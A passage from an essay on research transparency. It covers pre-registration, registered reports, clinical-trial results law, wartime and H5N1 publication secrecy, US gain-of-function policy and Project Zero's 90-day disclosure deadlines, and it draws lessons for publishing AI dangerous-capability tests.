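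Registration on its own made no detectable difference to the signs of p-hacking and publication bias, but both were weaker when researchers also filed a pre-analysis plan. Many registrations had no such plan, or had one too vague to constrain what the researchers did once they had the data. Almost any analysis is compatible with a vague plan, so it is also nearly impossible to show that researchers broke one.

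This result is more useful than a comparison of registered and unregistered work because it separates announcing a study from committing to an analysis. It does not prove that plans make researchers more careful, since careful researchers may be more likely to write plans. Funders may also require plans for expensive projects, which tend to have larger samples and less need for a lucky result.

### Registered reports

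A registered report also involves the journal. The researchers submit their introduction and methods before they collect data, and reviewers criticise the design while it can still be improved. The journal then either rejects the proposal or accepts it in principle, which means that it will publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the researchers carry out the study as agreed. After the study, reviewers check that the paper followed the plan and that its conclusions fit the data.

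Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports that they found in psychology up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper was reported as supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Some of this gap probably comes from which questions researchers choose. They may prefer the format for claims they doubt, including replications of other people's findings, because publication is assured even if the claim fails, and save their safest ideas for ordinary journals. Scheel and colleagues discuss several explanations and consider it plausible that less publication bias and fewer false positives account for part of the gap.

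Other evidence suggests that the ordinary papers' rate is too high to reflect how often their hypotheses are correct. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 54 journals, with samples large enough to detect nearly any effect of the original size. Only 151 (55%) replicated. Far more should have if 96% of psychologists' hypotheses were correct and their papers reported effect sizes accurately.

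None of these comparisons randomly assigned studies to be registered. A journal could run such a test by offering acceptance in principle to a random half of the proposals it likes and asking the rest to submit in the usual way. Without one, the case for registration rests on several imperfect comparisons that point in the same direction and have different weaknesses. Changes over time might explain the heart trial results, but they can't explain a gap between registered reports and other papers from the same field and period. The choice of question might explain the registered report results, but it is a less obvious explanation for the heart trials, because one agency supported all of them.

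Registered reports are the closest thing in science to the publication rule for dangerous capability tests. In both, publication does not depend on the result, the content follows an agreed plan, and an outsider rules on departures from that plan. A psychologist whose registered report has been accepted also gains much less from a striking result, because the paper will appear anyway. An AI company that promises to publish any result still has just as much reason to want a good one, because the result may determine whether it can launch a product. Registered reports also do not bind researchers who abandon a study and withdraw the paper, a gap that the rule for the invented study closes.

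### Outcomes that changed on the way to publication

A registered plan helps only if someone compares it with the published paper. In studies that made this comparison for medical trials, a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. Researchers had dropped it, replaced it, made it a secondary outcome or changed when they measured it.

*COMPare*, a project at Oxford's Centre for Evidence Based Medicine, tried to correct such discrepancies as they appeared. Its team checked 67 new trials in five leading medical journals against their registry entries and protocols, and wrote to the journal whenever a paper left out planned outcomes or added new ones without explanation. The papers added an average of more than five undeclared outcomes each. The team sent letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

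All five journals had publicly endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which let researchers change outcomes after a trial has begun if they declare and explain the change. Some editors objected to the project anyway. One objection was that planned outcomes and methods can turn out to be poor or simply wrong, and that although planning matters, "it is not an altar at which to worship". This is a fair defence of changing a plan, but not of doing so without telling readers, which was the COMPare team's complaint. The *New England Journal of Medicine* cited limited space in its reply to the team, which is a weak reason for omitting a sentence disclosing a changed outcome.

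Psychology has a similar problem. When researchers compared published experiments with the questionnaires participants had filled in, they found that about 40% of the papers failed to report every experimental condition and about 70% left out at least one outcome. Reported effects were about twice as large as omitted ones and about three times as likely to be statistically significant. This is direct evidence of the selection described in the theory of twenty tests and one headline, because the researchers could see both the published and the unpublished results.

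Even a paper promoting registration can misdescribe its own registration. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had spent six years discovering 16 new effects and repeating one another's experiments. They reported that the effects replicated at a high rate, and credited practices including large samples and pre-registration. One author headed the Center for Open Science, a leading advocate of registration. UC Santa Barbara, home to one of the laboratories, promoted the work as proof that such practices succeed.

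Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, then looked for the registrations and could not find one for the main analyses. After an investigation of more than seven months, the journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In its notice, the journal cited a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the paper had stated that these were preregistered. The journal also found that the authors had chosen measures and analyses after seeing the data and had misstated what the project originally set out to test.

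Jessica Hullman, one of the reviewers the journal consulted, describes the case in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The paper claimed that the laboratories had also registered their pilot studies, but she found only a handful of those registrations. She also thinks the authors had time to correct the problem, because reviewers had asked about the pilots before publication. The same criticism applies to the journal, which had the same reviews and published the paper anyway. The authors contested some of the objections and planned a new paper.

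The retraction shows that readers, reviewers and editors may accept the word "preregistered" without opening the file, though it is little evidence of whether registration reduces bias. Outsiders could find the problem because the project's materials were public, but they did so only after the paper had been in print for months and the claim had reached the press. An AI company's claim that it followed a preregistered protocol deserves no more trust than the paper's claim did unless someone can read the protocol and its date.

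### Results that US law requires

The FDA Amendments Act gives medicine something close to a compulsory publication rule. Sponsors of most trials of FDA-regulated products, other than the earliest safety studies, must post their results, good or bad, on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. A 2016 regulation set out the details, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

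DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. Compliance had not improved since the middle of 2018.

In April 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry, compared with 36% in DeVito and colleagues' study. If the two counts cover comparable trials, the gap has narrowed by perhaps six points in more than six years. Late posting also persists. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit.

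Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026), Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who write about FDA compliance, say they think companies do this in only a limited number of cases. In their experience, most reporting failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible, and sometimes the sponsor no longer exists.

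DeVito and colleagues' data give the lawyers some support. Drug and device companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-commercial sponsors had, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. If money were the main reason for silence, companies should have done worse. These data don't show whether the missing results were bad. Turner could check this because the FDA's files included the results, and almost all the gaps were among failed trials. A poor reporting rate is therefore weak evidence that sponsors withheld results out of self-interest, unless someone can see what they left out.

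The law allows fines of up to $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). A sponsor who ignored a formal notice for a year could owe about $5.5 million. The FDA has never collected a fine. It first sends a private warning, and it sent 232 of these between 2013 and April 2026. If that fails, it can issue a public notice of noncompliance, and it may impose a fine if the sponsor does nothing for another 30 days. A July 2026 copy of the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices listed eight since 2021, and the penalties column was empty. In October 2026 the agency sent two more, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

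By comparison, the FDA sent reminders in March 2026 to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, had petitioned the agency to use its power to fine. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its private warnings. Fines may also have become harder to impose. According to Morgan Lewis (2025), another law firm, a recent Supreme Court decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, limits agencies' power to levy penalties through their own internal procedures.

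Even so, the law seems to have raised reporting. *Design, reporting, and research focus of neurology and psychiatry drug trials (2020–2023)* found that sponsors had posted results for about 20% of completed trials from before 2007 and about 60% of those since. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had posted summary results for 46% of 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Earlier work found a rate of 77% for trials that federal rules covered. About a fifth of the California trials had produced no results, not even a conference poster, five years after they ended. Trials under a federal mandate may differ in other ways, such as having better-funded sponsors, but a legal duty appears to help even when nobody enforces it.

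A duty to publish might also discourage testing, as the theory predicts. Kaplan found that the number of studies behind each new drug has declined steadily since 2016, and that from 2017 the most common number was one. The new reporting rules came into force at about the same time, but so did the 21st Century Cures Act, and the FDA was becoming more flexible about the evidence it would accept. Companies that need fewer studies to win approval will run fewer, whether or not they must publish them, so the decline doesn't show whether the reporting rules discouraged testing.

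### What the better registries had in common

Sponsors published results most reliably when somebody with power over them already knew the study existed. The FDA can see every late-stage trial of a drug because it can refuse approval. It also sometimes requires further studies as a condition of approval. RAPS's *Study* (2026), a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes research which found that sponsors had completed these further studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and had published the vast majority of the results. The FDA had asked for each study by name, so it could easily notice a missing one.

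A registry is less effective when the sponsor controls the information that would reveal a breach. Under the US rule, the deadline for reporting results depends on when the trial finished, and the sponsor reports that date. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers left finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid disclosing results. The theory predicts this loophole for any announcement without a firm end date. Setting a fixed date at registration, and allowing extensions only with public reasons, would close most of the loophole.

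The economics trials showed that the level of detail also mattered, but someone still has to check the paper against the plan. In a registered report, reviewers do this before publication and can hold the paper back. COMPare's volunteers did the same check after publication, and the journals could ignore them. The Bennett Institute's public website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* applies the idea to the reporting law by naming sponsors with overdue trials and counting the days overdue. Its data were current to November 2026. DeVito and colleagues, who built it, hoped that public exposure would make up for weak enforcement. Reporting rates have improved too little to show that it has.

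Small penalties can work if sponsors expect them. All six sponsors that received a notice of noncompliance between 2021 and 2024 have a response letter on the FDA's list, dated three and a half to ten months after the notice. UAEM, the campaign group behind the petition, agrees that notices nearly always produce the missing results. They may work because they are public. Morgan Lewis warns that a publicly traded company may have to tell investors about a notice, and that shareholders could sue if it doesn't. But the FDA has sent only ten notices in more than five years, so most sponsors have little to fear.

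### Where drug trials and AI tests differ

A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, and the classic abuse is to hide a trial that found none. An AI developer facing a regulator wants its dangerous capability test to find nothing. Kaplan and Irvin welcomed the rise in null results as a sign of honesty, but in AI a null result would sometimes be what the developer hoped for. Registration would not stop a developer from getting one with a weak test, since a weak test is as easy to register as a strong one. Registration still guards against hype, because a company promoting its model wants a striking result, as a drug company does.

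The closest medical counterpart to a dangerous capability is a side effect, since the company would prefer not to find it. The evidence on registration covers side effects much less than benefits. Turner and colleagues list their focus on benefits and not safety as a limitation, and Kaplan and Irvin classify trials mainly by whether the treatment helped. Journals now publish more of the failed antidepressant trials, but that doesn't establish that companies have become equally open about harm.

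AI testing is also much faster than clinical trials. A heart trial takes years, has one sponsor and one main outcome, and needs hundreds or thousands of patients, so a registry can list it in a single entry. Engineers can run an automated test hundreds of times in a week, on a model that changes between runs, with different prompts and tools. Requiring an entry for each run would make the registry unusable, but requiring one only for the "official" run would let the developer choose which run that was. A workable rule would require the developer to register the model version, the test and the number of planned runs, and then report every run.

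Clinical trial results also rarely contain information that could help someone cause harm, so the law can require sponsors to report the results of every covered trial and treat a failure to report as a violation. Sponsors can apply for a certificate that delays reporting, but they must still report eventually. A dangerous capability test may produce details that nobody should ever publish, and trial law has no category for those. A registry of AI tests would need such a category, and a reviewer who can read the withheld details, as FDA reviewers could read the unpublished antidepressant trials.

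## Case histories from physics and biology: secrecy rules and dangerous findings

Physicists in 1939 and flu researchers in 2011 both made discoveries whose details might help someone build a weapon. Neither group had agreed beforehand how to handle such a result, and both tried to settle the rules when journals had the papers. The United States has been writing rules in advance for dangerous biology research since 2012, so its record shows how such rules work in practice.

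### Szilard's proposal and Joliot's answer

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split, a process called fission. News of the discovery reached New York in January 1939. Physicists saw that if each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He had patented an early idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that laboratories in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and that secrecy was contrary to scientific practice. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened next from private papers and interviews (*Scientists with a secret*, 1976).

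Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory might run the same experiments. He warned that fission could lead to extremely dangerous bombs and said he would cable if the New York physicists agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

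Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When he learned of the French paper, he argued that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He also thought that American silence would force Joliot to cooperate, since the French would be sharing their results without seeing any American ones.

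On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled a full proposal to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The proposal was a workable outline of a publication rule because it settled who would see the results and protected credit for discoveries. But it named nobody to judge when printing would be safe, so a delay could have lasted indefinitely.

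Most of the others agreed. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington that was also studying uranium committed to withholding future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results. The plan's supporters also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

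Joliot's team refused to join the pact to withhold papers. Joliot believed in open international science, but most of the team's other reasons concerned how they expected other people to act. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees had thought up. If rivals published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private copies of withheld papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. They thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind physicists then had in mind, made from tons of natural uranium.

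A press report made matters worse by implying that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery, but that group had seen a different, harmless kind of neutron, which emerges seconds after fission. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, instead blames a letter in the *Physical Review* sent before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In both versions, Joliot had reason to think that others were publishing. Szilard cabled an explanation, but on 7 April Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

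That day the French sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, and the Columbia group had estimated two, so readers saw the more alarming estimate first. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to the German education ministry and War Office. The Columbia group gave up withholding its papers and told the *Physical Review* to print them.

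The failure looks like a case of the unilateralist's curse, since the party most willing to publish decided for everyone. Joliot was also competing for credit and funds, which the simple model leaves out. An agreement made before the discovery, with known members and the support of leading physicists, would have answered most of his objections, though probably not the one based on his belief in openness.

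It is less clear whether an agreement would have done much good. German chemists had discovered fission, and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves. Still, Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were running this kind of experiment at the time, although both believed that laboratories everywhere were. Their silence might therefore have gained some months. But the French paper also alerted Britain, where Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in 1940 how a small amount of a rare form of uranium could make a bomb.

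### How American journals closed in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept printing papers on it. The US government's uranium committee did very little. As late as April 1940, the most it offered Szilard was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back a paper on nuclear reactor design. He also proposed paying young physicists who withheld their work, because they needed publications to make their names.

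Szilard persuaded others to withhold two results that later proved important. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, and complied only when a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked too. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, abandoned carbon for heavy water, and were short of it throughout the war. The other result was a prediction by Louis Turner at Princeton that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, a new element that could itself undergo fission and offered the easiest route to a bomb.

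A sensitive paper got past the system in June 1940, when the *Physical Review* published Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's work on making neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They had not seen any connection with bombs, and Turner's paper, which would have shown them one, was secret. Honest authors can therefore miss a danger in their own work, particularly when secrecy hides the facts that make it dangerous.

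Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already organising a better system. He used his seat on a National Research Council committee to write to journal editors. Under his plan, editors sent fission papers to a committee, whose members passed them around by mail and released the harmless ones. A limited number of researchers could read the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

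The war made Breit's task much easier than Szilard's. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. But Breit's design was also better. It worked through journals, so one reluctant laboratory could not block it. It named the people who would decide what to publish, and it offered later credit to authors who held back their papers. It needed only one country's editors to cooperate, since the British and French had already stopped publishing such work.

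Stopping publication entirely could alert rivals to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing in foreign journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Disclosure theory predicts this kind of inference when a rule silences only dangerous findings. Flerov's letter may have changed little, though, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

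### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that seldom infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. Until 2011 scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then showed that it could in ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands introduced mutations into H5N1 and passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the milder 2009 pandemic flu virus.

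News of the work came out before any official review. Fouchier spoke about it at a scientific conference in September 2011, and two science magazines covered it that month, according to *H5N1*, an online timeline of the affair. One magazine stressed how easily someone could engineer a pandemic. Fouchier informed the NIH and the Dutch government at the end of the month, and the NIH then sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government.

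In December the board advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the details that would let someone recreate the viruses. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks might need those details to recognise a dangerous strain, but nobody had a system for giving them the full text. The World Health Organization worried that the affair could damage a recent international agreement on preparing for flu pandemics. Flu researchers agreed to pause this type of experiment.

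At a WHO technical meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised the papers, and the NSABB reviewed them again on 29 and 30 March in a closed session that included a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

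The majority decided that Fouchier's mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also expected the findings to help countries monitor the virus, and feared that censorship would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters concluded from the same revised paper that it would help someone misuse the research in the near term. They also doubted that knowing the mutations would help surveillance much, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing systems were too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain.

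Several things changed between the two recommendations, including the manuscripts, the unpublished data and the secret briefing, so outsiders cannot tell which of them persuaded the majority. Unlike later review panels, the board published its vote and the dissenters' reasons.

Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quoted the editor of *Nature* as ready to publish Kawaoka's paper, subject to any outstanding legal issues. The paper appeared in May. Fouchier's took longer because the Dutch government held that sending the methods to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology and required a licence under European law. Fouchier argued that the law exempted basic research, but he applied under protest, received the licence in late April and published in *Science* in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. An appeal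 court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether the export rules applied to such research.

### What an earlier rule would have changed

Before the H5N1 papers, the board had written a framework for judging research that others could misuse. It consulted that framework in March, but it had no binding procedure. The board noted that no specific guidelines existed for flu experiments like these, and that the danger should be dealt with early in the research, well before a manuscript was ready.

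A rule that took effect when the NIH funded the work would have brought in reviewers before the experiments began. If it had required the authors to give reviewers all their data at the outset, the board might have avoided advising redaction and then withdrawing the advice. A ban on public claims before review would have prevented months of alarm based on magazine reports. Most usefully, a rule that allowed redaction would have had to specify who could see the missing parts, so somebody would have discovered that no channel existed for sharing them before one was needed. The Dutch licensing dispute was a different kind of failure, because the law was already in place and the scientists had not thought it applied to a manuscript.

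With a publication rule in place, the 18 voting members would still have disagreed about the danger. They had the same papers, briefing and framework, and they split two to one. A rule could have specified who would decide and required them to publish their reasons, but it could not have determined whether a set of mutations was dangerous.

The two episodes are good evidence that one refusal can end a voluntary pact, that authors can overlook the danger in their own paper, and that a panel can change its mind when it sees more data. They don't show how often any of this happens. Nobody has a complete record of dangerous discoveries like the FDA's record of trials for the drugs it reviews, and the famous ones are mostly those that caused a public argument.

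Luck also makes it hard to judge these decisions by their outcomes. Keeping the carbon result secret looks wise mainly because the Germans then made their own mistake. Nobody is known to have misused the H5N1 papers, but that would be likely over a decade or so even if publishing them had been a serious error. Finally, in both cases the scientists who held the results, or at least their colleagues, wanted to publish, and the pressure for secrecy came from people worried about weapons. A company with an embarrassing test result has an incentive to hide it. The cases are therefore mostly useful for deciding how a publication rule should handle honest exceptions for hazardous details.

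### American rules from 2012 to 2026

The US government issued its first general policy on such research on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review of the H5N1 papers, and later issued several more.

| Date | Rule | What it settled in advance | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research (work that others could misuse) | Agencies regularly review the research they fund on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, including H5N1 | Pathogens that are not on the list |
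| Autumn 2014 | Funding pause | No funding for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | Other pathogens |
| 2017 | Review framework | The health department reviews proposals to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen before an agency funds them | No standard for deciding which proposals qualify |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Special review for a wider range of experiments | Little public detail about individual projects |
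| May 2025 | Executive order | Funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research stops until a new policy exists | Broad and vague wording |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | No funding for research with any of seven outcomes; a single body reviews borderline proposals | Most privately funded research |

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and most of it is harmless. The dispute is over the small part that could make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more people.

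Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the flu researchers resumed work in January 2013, about a year after stopping, and that further US rules followed in February. Laboratory accidents renewed the pressure in 2014, when staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mistakenly sent live anthrax to another laboratory and vials of smallpox turned up in an FDA cold room. The government paused funding for the riskiest virus work that autumn.

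The 2017 framework came closest to a standing review system for projects like Fouchier's. It required agencies in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The department then weighed the risks and benefits and gave the agency a recommendation. That recommendation was not binding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*, and the department had reviewed only three proposals by January 2023, all from the NIH.

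Three referrals in about five years might mean that few scientists proposed such work, or that agencies failed to refer proposals they should have. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal spending for Congress, could not rule out the second explanation. It found that the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated", so agencies could interpret the phrase differently. The framework's definition excluded pathogens circulating in nature, however dangerous. The auditors looked at the two awards under the framework that involved making pathogens more transmissible.

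The public learned little about these reviews. In 2023, GAO asked the department to disclose the reviewers' expertise and how they applied the criteria. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reported that the department still had not done so. The department told other federal bodies how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens, and what the risks and precautions were, but did not share this more widely. Some of its officials told GAO that they favoured publishing general information about the reviews.

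The Biden administration's replacement, issued in May 2024, brought more experiments under review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It was due to take effect in May 2025, the month President Trump signed an executive order calling for stricter limits. The NIH suspended projects in June. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that forty projects were on hold, about half related to tuberculosis.

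The order's deadlines passed without new rules, as Reason (2025) reported that September, and the suspensions became the policy in practice. The White House approved a replacement on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to any pathogen. It bans federal funding for work that could cause serious harm to society and that seeks, achieves or is substantially likely to achieve one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it escape immunity or reviving an extinct one. Fouchier's experiment would almost certainly fall under the ban, since it changed how the virus spread.

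Proposals that might lead to such an outcome go to a new review body, which should answer within 90 days. The policy specifies more about disclosure than its predecessors did. The body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations. It may leave out information that could compromise national security or laboratory security, along with confidential business information, sensitive personal details and intellectual property. The exceptions for business information and intellectual property protect commercial interests and are unrelated to weapons. The body decides what the exceptions cover, and no outsider checks its omissions against the list.

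Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the body and until 17 November to issue guidance to universities and other institutions. Those institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. The suspended projects cannot resume until both the guidance and the new review system are in place.

### The critics and the scientists

NSABB (2023) found that the 2017 framework focused too heavily on pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, so some research that could start a pandemic might escape review. This is a serious objection to any definition that requires both traits at the start, since an experiment might begin with a mild or slow-spreading virus.

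The 2026 policy avoids that problem by covering every pathogen, and scientists now complain that it covers too much. Their best example is the suspension of tuberculosis research, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Some of the halted work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to altering a pathogen. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology wants the government to spend money on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat illness. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

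How much the country loses depends on what the banned work would have achieved, and the benefits of past research are disputed. GAO's 2026 review found wide agreement that scientists had learned from the research how pathogens infect people and spread, but no such agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Most experts accepted that the research carries real safety and security risks.

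The secrecy of the reviews drew complaints from people who otherwise disagree. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, gave the 2024 policy an A minus for clarity, but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that its "transparency is far from transparent". He fears that officials could apply the 2026 policy too loosely or too strictly, because its wording permits both. A detailed annual report would let outsiders see which happens, but a report that lists only totals would leave them as uninformed as they were in 2023.

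The hardest criticism to answer is that researchers judge their own work first. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist applying for federal money must still state in writing whether the proposal could produce one of the seven outcomes. Answering yes leads to a full risk assessment and months of review, and may end the project, so a scientist with a borderline experiment has a strong incentive to answer no. McMillan and Abelson's neptunium paper shows that an honest scientist can also get this wrong. There is a good argument for starting with researchers, because they know their experiments best and reviewing every life sciences proposal from scratch would take an enormous staff. To discourage false answers, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and a scientist who answered falsely can lose five years of federal funding. Since the policy sets no minimum number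 of audits, the deterrent depends on how many the body chooses to carry out.

None of these rules settles the question the H5N1 papers raised of who decides whether a finished paper appears. The 2026 policy only suggests that journals "consider" special review of manuscripts on potentially dangerous research. It also provides no way to give sensitive findings to the officials who need them, although the advisory board called for one in 2012. Above all, the rules bind only institutions that take federal money. Others are encouraged to follow the policy, but requiring them to do so would take a new law. A company that paid for its own experiments, as AI developers do for most of their tests, could ignore it.

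## Software vulnerabilities: fixed deadlines and claims that can be checked later

Security researchers look for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use to steal data, crash a machine or take control of it. These flaws are often risky both to publish and to hide, and many researchers follow disclosure rules that no law requires. A researcher who finds a vulnerability in someone else's program usually tells the vendor (the company or volunteers responsible for it) privately, waits for a patch that removes the flaw, and then publishes the details. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Its weakness is that the vendor can delay publication for as long as it likes unless the researcher has set a deadline.

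### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero is a Google team that searches widely used software for vulnerabilities. Before it existed, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to publish a vulnerability. Many patches took more than six months, according to Google Project Zero (2019), and vendors left some flaws unpatched. Meanwhile, attackers were finding some of the same flaws.

The team therefore gives every vendor the same deadline. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If it doesn't, the team publishes on day 90. A vendor that needs up to 14 more days can ask for a grace period. The 90-day deadline drops to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. If a vendor replies that the flaw is harmless or that it won't fix it,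 the team publishes the details, since the vendor has indicated that there is nothing to protect.

The team set these terms before finding any particular flaw because every vendor can think of a reason why it needs more time. Google also competes with many of the vendors, so if it negotiated each deadline separately, its decisions would look like attempts to hurt or favour particular companies.

By late July 2025 Project Zero had applied the 90-day deadline to 2,131 flaws, and vendors had patched 95.5% of them in time. That figure counts patches released during the 14-day grace period, which the team introduced in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors patched 1,629 within 90 days and 238 during the grace period, and missed both limits for the other 60. They missed the 90-day mark for 17% of flaws before the change (35 of 204) and 15% after it, so the grace period accounts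 for most of the improvement in the overall rate.

Google has granted longer extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases. It lists each one with the number of days that passed, up to 216 for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor design flaws. Google decides on its own exceptions, which would be a serious weakness if it didn't publish the list.

The evidence that the deadline made vendors faster is weaker. Project Zero reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another began issuing security updates twice as often. The team chose these examples itself, and both vendors may have had other reasons to improve.

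### Announcing a flaw before describing it

In a trial that began on 29 July 2025, Project Zero also announces each report within about a week of sending it. The notice names the vendor, the product, the date and the deadline, and contains no technical detail (Willis, 2025). Willis, who introduced the trial, mainly wanted to help companies, such as phone makers, that build another vendor's component into their own products and may not know that a patch is coming. He expected the notices to draw attention to unfixed flaws but not to help attackers, since everyone already assumes that complex software has such flaws.

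These notices are the kind of advance announcement that disclosure theory recommends.

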